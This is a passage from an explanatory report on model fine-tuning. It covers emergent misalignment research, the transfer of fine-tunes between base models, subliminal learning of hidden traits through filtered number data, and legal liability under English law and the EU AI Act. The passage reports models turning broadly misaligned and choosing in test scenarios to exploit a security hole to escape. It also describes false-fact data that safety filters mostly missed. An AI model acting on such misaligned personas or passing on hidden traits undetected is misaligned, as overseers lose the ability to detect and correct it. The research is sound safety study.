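|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same size to the untouched model produced no misalignment. The persona subspace was therefore necessary for the misalignment to form, and adding it was enough to cause misalignment in this model. Nadaf extracted the subspace before the harmful fine-tune, so the fine-tune cannot have created it.

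Once misalignment had formed, the subspace mattered less. Removing it while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers cut misalignment by only 36%. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning also failed:

- Subtracting the part of the weight difference that lay along the subspace did not reduce misalignment. This part was only 0.3% of the whole difference.
- Removing the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream gave a model that became misaligned at the same injection strength as an unedited one. About 97% of the subspace had formed again within the part that Nadaf had cleared.
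- Trying to remove a general tendency to misbehave while keeping the ability to portray a bad character damaged the second more than the first.

All three edits used the same method to translate the subspace from activations into weights, and the resulting weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than expected by chance. Another method might work better, but the result shows that separation can succeed in activations and still fail in weights. Blocking weight changes along the subspace during training also made almost no difference, as 26.6% of answers were misaligned with the block and 26.7% without it.

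Removing the subspace during fine-tuning also prevented the narrow behaviour, which is the study's most serious limit. In the subject the model was trained on, the share of answers that followed the harmful training fell from 90% to zero. The experiment therefore did not separate the narrow lesson from its spread to other subjects, which would have required a model that gives bad advice in one subject and behaves well elsewhere. Removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all.

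It is also unclear whether pre-training or post-training created the subspace, because Nadaf extracted it from an instruction-tuned model. The subspace overlaps considerably with the direction that represents the Assistant, but removing only the part that did not overlap still prevented all the misalignment. Extracting the subspace from checkpoints before and during post-training would help settle the question of its origin. All the measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

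Nadaf's data also support the role of intent less than the original control did. The first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. Ordinary chat data raised it more than either. In the finished models, educational code led to at least as much misalignment (4.5 to 8.0%) as insecure code without an explanation (1.8 to 5.2%). Part of the effect therefore seems to be a general drift that occurs with almost any fine-tuning, and this drift may have hidden the effect of intent in this model.

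### Tracing persona features to web text

If pre-training created the persona features, we should be able to find the texts they came from. Vetter and colleagues first looked for features that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened in their four models. These included features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to break a model's safety rules. Features for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant had weakened. They chose about 30 candidate features per model and used them to steer the well-behaved versions.

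Gemma 3 27B has a feature that is active on requests to adopt an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering the model with this feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning of the same model had reached at most 35%. Only about a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment, but random features from the same pool almost never did. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment to about 1% in some fine-tuned models. As with Nadaf's subspace, the features existed before the harmful fine-tune, but all four models had been through post-training. A feature for attempts to break safety rules could well come partly from safety training, which uses many examples of such attempts.

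The team then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that had caused misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. To test whether this content could cause misalignment by itself, they fine-tuned models on three kinds of data: the raw documents, human-written documents edited into answers, and new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the documents as inspiration.

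The edited documents did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time, and raw documents were even less effective. The AI-written pairs produced up to 10.4% misalignment in Gemma 3, with less than 10% incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents reached only 4.0% at the same learning rate, so the content of the documents had some effect. But the same content had little effect unless it was written as an assistant's answer. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one.

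This does not yet trace misalignment to particular texts. The developers have not published the models' pre-training data, so the million documents came from another model's corpus. A document can also activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it. The only direct test would be to add or remove such documents and pre-train again, which the team could not afford.

The answers may not need to be AI-written, either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning on human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, also caused broad misalignment. The lowest-rated answers caused more of it than the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated answers caused some. This suggests that the question-and-answer format matters more than who wrote the text. The effect of the highest-rated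 answers is also further evidence of a general drift, since good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach malice.

### Changing the pre-training data

In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues experimented on pre-training itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They tested each model on scenarios with two possible actions, such as reporting a security hole or using it to escape.

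| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These models had no post-training, so the differences came from the pre-training data. The team had written the synthetic documents around the questions in the first column, so the second column shows whether the effects extended to other questions. The good examples helped in both columns, while the bad ones only affected the questions they matched.

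The team then gave all four models the same post-training, with over two million example conversations followed by preference training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with ordinary pre-training data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. The model with extra bad examples had been the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour in pre-training may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

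Behaving better before fine-tuning did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. When the team fine-tuned the four models on bad medical, risky financial or extreme sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pre-training data consistently led to lower rates. The filtered model had seen very little about misbehaving AI systems, so stories about evil AI are probably not needed for the personas to form. Filtering left in stories about human villains, and the features that Vetter and colleagues found suggest that those are enough.

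The scenarios were simple two-way choices, the team pre-trained each version only once, and post-training was lighter than at a frontier laboratory. But differences as large as 45% versus 9% are unlikely to be due to chance, and the null result on emergent misalignment held for all three kinds of harmful advice.

### What sets the amount of misalignment

Rates of emergent misalignment vary widely between experiments. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. Yet Vetter and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in all four of their models, the smallest of which had 7 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen data sets using the same procedure, and concluded that the rate depends on the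 data, the model and the training set-up. The rate in one experiment is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in a different fine-tune.

Changing the training settings alone can remove most of the misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of performance on the task. Stopping early also avoided misalignment in most cases, because models learned the task first and became misaligned later. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell, and that changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce clearly better behaviour at the same loss. The two findings are compatible, since the loss can keep falling after a model has mastered its task.

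The method of fine-tuning also matters. In Drake and Eberstadt's tests on insecure code, a rank-1 LoRA adapter made 10.4% of answers misaligned, a rank-64 adapter 1.3%, and full fine-tuning almost none. They suggest that a small adapter is too small to learn a separate solution to the coding task, so training uses the existing persona as a shortcut, while with a larger update the model can learn to write insecure code without that persona. This pattern is not general, because bad medical advice caused about 22% misalignment even with full fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little effect from insecure code at any rank.

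The base model also influences which questions get harmful answers after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted how harmless a model's answer to a question would be after harmful fine-tuning from the model's activations on that question before it. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions, whether the activations came from the purely pre-trained model or its instruction-tuned version. Much of the rest depended on the fine-tuning data, since different data sets led to harmful answers on different questions.

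Fine-tuning can misalign a model even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. In mathematics, slightly wrong answers led to 4% misalignment and absurdly wrong ones to over 60%. The less probable the answers were under the original model, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to open questions but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

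The same team then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events, using either training data that only asserted the falsehood or data that described a whole world in which it was true. The world descriptions caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because they changed what the model represented as true. Among the models trained on bare assertions, misalignment was higher the more strongly a probe still favoured the true version.

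This pattern fits the persona account quite well, because someone who keeps asserting what they know to be false is dishonest, and activations associated with dishonesty did increase. It also means nobody can judge the risk of a data set by reading it alone, because a false statement may contradict what one base model learned in pre-training but be new information to another. Safety filters flagged at most 2.2% of the false-fact data.

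### Trigger, content and breadth

In every experiment with a matched control, fine-tuning triggered the misbehaviour, but not all of the misbehaviour's content came from the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues' model learned to write insecure code from its fine-tuning examples, but its praise for dictators must have come from earlier training, since those examples contained only code. The source is more likely to be pre-training than instruction tuning, because fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned a purely pre-trained model almost as much as an instruction-tuned one. However, recent pre-training data often contain text written by post-trained models, which makes the effects of the two stages harder to separate.

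The breadth of the misalignment cannot be assigned to the base model or the fine-tune alone. The four-score table from the first section can be filled in using the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight questions as the score. GPT-4o scored about 20 after fine-tuning, and chat models of this kind score close to 0 before it. An untrained network would score 0 before and after fine-tuning, because it cannot write a coherent answer and 6,000 examples of code would not teach it to. Almost all of the 20 points therefore come from the interaction between the base model and the fine-tune.

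Some misbehaviour is already present in the base model. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time before any fine-tuning, so a company that adapted such a model would inherit that tendency. The backdoor, by contrast, came from the fine-tuning. To tell whether a fault came from the base model or the fine-tune, an investigator needs at least the base model, the fine-tuning data and a control fine-tune on harmless data of the same type.

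## Does the same fine-tuning have the same effect on a different base model?

If the effect of fine-tuning didn't depend on the base model, it would carry over unchanged to any other base. This can be tested by applying the same fine-tuning to a different base. In the four-score example, the second base was an untrained network, and the gain from fine-tuning fell from 70 points to 5. Real cases are less extreme, because the second base may be a later version of the same model, its instruction-tuned version or another company's model.

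If the same fine-tuning has different effects on two base models, its effect depends on the base. Finding the same effect in both is weaker evidence that the base doesn't matter, because most base models learn from much the same web text and may all have learned something the effect depends on. For instance, emergent misalignment appears in several model families, though at different rates, and would not appear in an untrained network.

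### Weight differences between close relatives

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) swapped the instruction tuning of Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each version, they subtracted the pre-trained weights from the instruction-tuned weights, then added the difference to the other version's pre-trained model without further training. The table gives the gain over the pre-trained model in percentage points.

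| Test | 3.0 fine-tune on 3.0 | 3.0 fine-tune on 3.1 | 3.1 fine-tune on 3.1 | 3.1 fine-tune on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 11.5 | 10.6 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.5 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 42.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 | 42.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | −1.8 | −1.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 |

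On MATH, the gain depended almost entirely on which fine-tuning was used, rather than on the base model. GPQA was the main exception. But this was an easy test, because the two pre-trained models scored within two points of each other on every benchmark.

The effect was less stable when the bases differed in ability. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on single languages and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the Turkish changes raised Llama 3.0's score by 12.4 points and Llama 3.1's by 15.5. The Sinhala changes raised Llama 3.0's score by 5.7 points but lowered Llama 3.1's by 0.7. Llama 3.1 already scored higher in Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

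They then took five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B as base models and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 31.9 points for the earliest checkpoint and by 10.0 for the last, which had already been trained on data chosen to improve science and mathematics. The next table shows the effect of adding the resulting weight differences to the last checkpoint.

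| Weight difference added to the last checkpoint | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Learned after 300,000 steps | 19.6% |
| Learned after 600,000 steps | 17.3% |
| Learned at the end of general pre-training | 70.3% |
| Learned halfway through the final stage | 77.1% |
| Learned on the last checkpoint itself | 75.5% |

Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning a nearby checkpoint to the last checkpoint worked as well as fine-tuning the last checkpoint itself, but adding those from a distant checkpoint destroyed most of the model's ability in mathematics. Lin and colleagues suggest that a transfer works when the two models are linearly connected, meaning that no barrier of high loss lies on the straight line between their weights. All five checkpoints came from one training run, so fine-tuning may fail to transfer even when one model descends directly from the other.

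Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, move a difference from a purely pre-trained model to its instruction-tuned version. With W_B for the pre-trained weights and W_I for the instruction-tuned ones, the new weights are

W_I + (Tune(W_B) − W_B),

where Tune(W_B) is the result of fine-tuning the pre-trained model. The two starting points are very close. In Llama 3.1 8B, the total absolute difference between them was only 1.6% of the total absolute size of both sets of weights.

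Wu and colleagues used 2,000 examples of instructions to compare this transfer with fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model directly. Direct fine-tuning lowered the average score of Qwen3-4B from 68.0 to 65.7, while the transferred difference raised it to 69.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods scored almost the same, at 56.0 and 56.2. The Qwen result shows that the starting point affects both which weight changes the data produce and what those changes do. For Qwen3-8B, the first gradient was 3.25 times as large when training started from the instruction-tuned model as when it started from the pre-trained one.

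### Weight differences between unrelated models

Models that start from different random weights arrange their hidden units differently, as explained in the section on merging. Suppose unit 1 responds to stripes and unit 2 to circles in one model, and the reverse in another. If fine-tuning the first model to recognise zebras strengthens unit 1, applying the same weight changes to the second model would make it respond more to circles.

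In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) took the weight changes from fine-tuning one CLIP model and added them to another with the same architecture but different pre-training data. The second model's accuracy fell from 46.0% to 24.0% on house numbers and from 49.0% to 41.4% on satellite photographs. They then reordered the weight changes to match the first model's units to the most similar units in the second, pairing whole attention heads before the units inside them. Adding the reordered changes raised accuracy above the second model's original level by 3.6 and 5.0 points. The original fine-tuned models had reached over 95% on both tasks, so most of the effect still did not carry over. Many units in separately trained models probably have no exact counterparts, in which case no reordering can fully align the models.

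Two other methods change the difference before adding it. GradFix, from *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025), uses the signs of the new model's gradients to filter out changes that would work against the task. Theseus, from *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026), converts the difference to fit a model of a different width. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compared the two methods on pairs of models with the same architecture, adding two tasks at once. GradFix raised accuracy on the two tasks by 13.7 and 16.9 points, and Theseus by less than one point, although Theseus was not designed for this setting. GradFix needs labelled examples of the task, so some of its gain may come from the labels instead of the old fine-tune.

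### Differences in output probabilities

Models with unrelated weights can still share a vocabulary, which makes it possible to transfer a fine-tune through their outputs. Emulated fine-tuning (2023) and proxy tuning (2024) do this with a small model and a large one. The developer fine-tunes only the small model, then adds the change in its log-probabilities to those of the large base model. For each possible next token y,

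log p(y) = log p_large(y) + log p_small,tuned(y) − log p_small(y) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This could work because of the reward formula from the section on capabilities, in which the best fine-tuned distribution is the base model's probability times exp(R/β)/Z. Dividing the small tuned model's probabilities by the small base model's leaves exp(R/β)/Z, where only the reward R varies between answers. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by this ratio and rescaling them therefore gives the distribution that the same reward would ideally produce on the large model. The argument is exact only for complete answers and a small model that has reached the optimum. In practice, the methods work one token at a time and also pass on the small model's mistakes.

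A fine-tune can make the same contribution to the log-probabilities of two models and still have very different effects on their behaviour. Suppose a small model starts its answer to a risky request with "Sorry" 20% of the time and "Sure" 80% of the time, and safety training reverses these figures. The odds of "Sorry" have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. The same addition on the log scale would take a large base model that said "Sorry" 50% of the time to 94%, but one that said it 1% of the time to only 14%.

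### Agreement between different models

Park and Cho asked whether fine-tuning on the same task changes different models in the same way. They used six vision-language models that had only been pre-trained. These models score how well an image matches a text by the cosine similarity between the two representations. Park and Cho fine-tuned each model separately on eight image-classification tasks. For each task, they took a fixed sample of training images and made a table of how much fine-tuning had changed each similarity, with a row for each image and a column for each class name. If the match between a photograph and "forest" rose from 0.20 to 0.28, the entry was 0.08. A task's table has the same shape for every model, so one can compare the tables even when the models' weights have nothing in common.

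Tables from different models trained on the same task had a mean cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for tables from one model trained on different tasks, so the task mattered more than the model. Some similar tasks were exceptions. For example, the tables for two sets of satellite and aerial images had a cosine similarity of 0.573 within a single model.

With a cosine of 0.473, much of the effect of fine-tuning could still depend on the base model. If each table is the sum of a shared part and a model-specific part, and the model-specific parts are unrelated, the shared part accounts for about 47% of the table's squared length. Some of the agreement is also inevitable, because any model that learns to label forests correctly has to raise the similarity between forest images and the word "forest".

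To transfer a task, Park and Cho changed the new model's last layer so that its similarities shifted as specified in the table. Adding two tasks from two other models raised accuracy on them from 61.0% to 79.1% and 72.6%. These gains were 80% and 74% of those the method achieved with the new model's own tables. A random table of the same size lowered accuracy to about 32%, so the gains depended on the tables' content. The method needs unlabelled images and class names from the task. Two of the eight tasks gained at most two points from transfer.

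### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, is an unusual case in which the effect of fine-tuning data depends strongly on the base model. In their main experiment, they told a chat model (the teacher) to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining answers, without the instruction. When they asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, it often named the animal the teacher had been told to love. They found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but generally not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

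Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In simplified form, let τ be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and g the gradient of one of the student's outputs on a number prompt. To first order, the two models' outputs differ by g·τ. A training step with learning rate η that reduces this gap changes the student's weights by η(g·τ)g. The dot product of this step with τ is η(g·τ)², which is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards it, or at least not away from it. A different base model has a different gradient and its individual weights play different roles, so the argument no longer applies. Even with the same base model, the argument does not guarantee that the preference will transfer, because a step can point very slightly towards the teacher and leave the preference unchanged.

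Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction in the activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations similarly. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference for cats. The researchers argue that such a direction affects both what a model says about cats and which numbers it writes, and that the effect on numbers is specific to the model. Filtering leaves only the effect on numbers, which other models cannot use to learn the preference. Consistent with this, steering Qwen with its own trait directions made it better at predicting numbers Qwen had written under the same trait, while steering OLMo with its own directions made it worse at predicting them.

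### Is it only an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank of the student's adapter. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and absent under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, a rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt during the test, the figure was 12.9%. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

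The claim about LoRA now looks too strong. The dependence on rank largely comes from using the same learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate is tuned to each rank, low ranks also pass on the preference, and high ranks and full fine-tuning do so when trained on many more number sequences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small model that had only been pre-trained. Their experiments do not contradict the sensitivity to the prompt, which is a separate result.

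Tang and colleagues also tested which features the teacher and student need to share. They retrained or selected versions of Pythia-160M that had different starting weights or saw the pre-training data in a different order. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median increase |
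|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but the effect is usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined.

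Even within one pre-training run, checkpoints differed in how well they passed on a preference and how readily they acquired one. The product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained 95 to 98% of the variation in Pythia. The fine-tuning data and the base model therefore interact, although in a very regular way. Training on the same numbers has a large effect on a receptive base model and almost none on an unreceptive one.

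When the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities on ordinary text, a shared base no longer gave an advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the probability of the animal's name, even where the name never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of a version of this training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between two Pythia models of different sizes. Ordinary text can also carry more meaning than numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City between model families.

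### How much is portable?

Nearly the whole effect of a fine-tune can transfer between closely related models, provided that the new base does not already have the ability that the fine-tune adds. Between unrelated models, the weight difference is useless without realignment. A description of the intended change in behaviour can transfer instead, but the new model must implement it with its own features. Park and Cho's figures of 74 and 80% are encouraging, but they are not estimates for language models, because they apply to image classification and measure the share of what their own method could achieve.

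An investigator learns more by repeating the fine-tuning on a second base model than by transferring the weight changes to it, since the transfer may fail only because the two models' units don't correspond. If the fault appears on several unrelated bases, the data were enough to cause it in ordinary pre-trained models, but if it appears on only one, something particular to that base was also necessary. Checking the data alone is not enough, because in subliminal learning the same list of numbers can change one model's preferences and barely affect another's.

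## Who is responsible when a fine-tuned model causes harm?

Suppose a company fine-tunes another company's instruction-tuned model to answer questions about medicines and sells the result. The fine-tuned model recommends a dangerous dose, and a customer who follows the advice falls ill.

"Who is responsible?" could be a causal question about what each company's training contributed to the answer, which the earlier sections discuss. It could also be a question about legal liability (who has to compensate the customer), regulatory duty (which company had to test or document the model beforehand), or moral blame (who acted badly).

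The questions of who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who owes compensation and who broke a regulation can have different answers. In a study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, fine-tuning on false facts misaligned a model, even though safety filters passed nearly all of the data. A company that used such data in good faith would have caused the misbehaviour without deserving much blame, but it might still owe compensation under laws that don't require fault. A company that never writes its legally required documentation breaks a regulatory duty even if its model harms nobody.

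### Two tests of causation

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the base model would have answered the customer's question safely, but fine-tuning on subtly bad advice made it unreliable on many subjects. The fine-tuning passes the test because the customer would otherwise have received a safe answer. The base model company's work also passes, since training on the same data without the base model would have produced a network that could hardly write a sentence. The effects of skipping each stage added up to more than the total effect in the four-score example, but that doesn't matter here because the test doesn't measure how much each stage contributed.

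A negligence case calls for a narrower comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. The relevant experiments are therefore those that test the precaution the defendant failed to take. Suppose the customer claims that the maker of the base model should have filtered stories about misbehaving AI out of its pre-training data. Tice and colleagues found that such filtering did not consistently reduce emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning, so the claim would probably fail, even though the harm could not have happened without the base model.

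A claim that the fine-tuner trained the model too aggressively might be more likely to succeed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Civil courts decide what is more likely than not, so if careful training prevents about three in four harmful answers, it would probably have prevented the one at issue. However, courts can be wary of statistical arguments about single events, and the figure would have to be measured on the model in question.

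The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose the base model already had a fault that made it recommend the dangerous dose, and the fine-tuning data would have taught any competent model the same advice. Correcting only the fault or removing only the bad data would not have prevented the harm, so under a strict but-for test, neither company caused it.

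The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") in 1985 to deal with such cases, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of existing conditions that were together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not be sufficient without it. In this example, one such set contains the base model's fault, the sale and the customer's question, but not the bad data. Another contains the bad data and the base model's general competence, but not the fault. The fault and the bad data are each necessary to one set, so both are causes.

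If the harm required both the base model and the fine-tune, every set of conditions sufficient to cause it includes both. The NESS test and the but-for test therefore both count the base model and the fine-tune as causes, but neither test provides a way to weigh one against the other.

Applying NESS to a language model takes some care because models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model may answer a question dangerously once and safely the next time. The conditions are strictly sufficient only if they include those random choices, which an investigator can reproduce only if somebody recorded them.

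English law has another way of dealing with the problem, a principle called material contribution to damage. It can apply when several wrongdoers caused a harm but none of them passes the but-for test. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, discusses the principle in its final legal statement on AI harms, published in July 2026 and described in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). In the example, two waste plants, one of them using an AI system, negligently release equal amounts of waste and together push a river's pollution above a threshold. If the threshold is 10 units and each plant releases 6, both are but-for causes and the ordinary test is enough. If each releases 12, neither is a but-for cause, so the extra principle is needed. Courts have so far applied it mainly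 to industrial disease and clinical negligence.

### Responsibility without shares

All these tests identify far more causes than anyone would hold responsible. For example, the company that made the chips used to train the model was also necessary for the harm. The law therefore holds only some of the causes responsible, often without measuring how much each contributed.

The law sometimes assigns liability by role. If an English hospital trust buys a diagnostic tool and a defect in it harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect the patient. The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer. In other cases, control matters more. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that a company that only licensed its model to others might count as a publisher of the model's defamatory statements if it had enough practical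 ability to stop their further publication.

*AI liability clarified?* summarises the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. But the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

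When two parties are liable for the same harm, they are often jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can recover the whole sum from either. If the damages are €100,000, the injured person can claim all of it from the fine-tuner, which can then try to recover part of it from the maker of the base model. If the fine-tuner is bankrupt, the injured person can claim the €100,000 from the maker instead. The injured person does not have to show how much each stage of training contributed to the harm.

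Each company's share of liability only becomes an issue between the two companies. An English court sets the contribution it considers just and equitable given each party's responsibility, and it can consider fault as well as causation. One side might use a Shapley value or an AA-Score to support its argument, but that would not decide the matter. The companies can also agree on a split in advance, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin regard contracts as the most important legal framework in most commercial settings.

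### The AI Act's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is usually the party that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider too.

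Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP), as the indicator of such a change. A modifier normally counts as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead.

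| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Original compute known or possible to estimate | One third of the original compute |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute unknown, other general-purpose models | One third of 10²³ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²² |

The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission assumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider also has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The reason given for this is that the original provider could not reasonably have predicted the effects of such a large modification.

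The rule applies only to downstream companies. The original provider can train its own model further without creating a new one, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, it may be unclear which of them modified it, and the guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor.

The one-third rule appears unchanged in 2026. The main amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for modifiers. That summary gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission issued them on 18 July 2025. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, and three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's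 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who has to update the documentation when a fine-tune falls below the threshold. The original provider seems to be implicitly responsible, but may not know about the fine-tune because modifiers have no duty to report it. Orrick therefore advises providers to require reports and audit rights in their contracts. Providers that release their weights under an open-source licence have less room to do this, because they could lose the Act's open-source exemption if they restrict modification. It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together.

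### How well does compute measure change?

The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training compute of large transformers,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens. For the version with 14 billion parameters, this gives

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Now suppose somebody fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples, the number that Betley and colleagues used to discover emergent misalignment. If each example has 500 tokens and the model sees it once, there are 3 million training tokens, and the fine-tune takes

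6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

That is a six-millionth of the pre-training compute, or a two-millionth of the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens.

Fine-tunes this small can do serious harm. When Nadaf fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of this model on bad advice, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Such a fine-tune would still be 20,000 times below the threshold even if it used a hundred times as many tokens as in the calculation.

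Compute is also a poor guide to changes in capability. Hassid and colleagues made a Qwen2.5 model much better at mathematics by fine-tuning it on roughly 100 billion tokens, only 0.6% as many as were used in its pre-training.

| Modification | Compute compared with the original | Position relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of 500 tokens | 0.00002% | 2 million times below |
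| 100 billion tokens of mathematics | 0.6% | 60 times below |
| Modifier supplies three quarters of the total | 300% | 9 times above |

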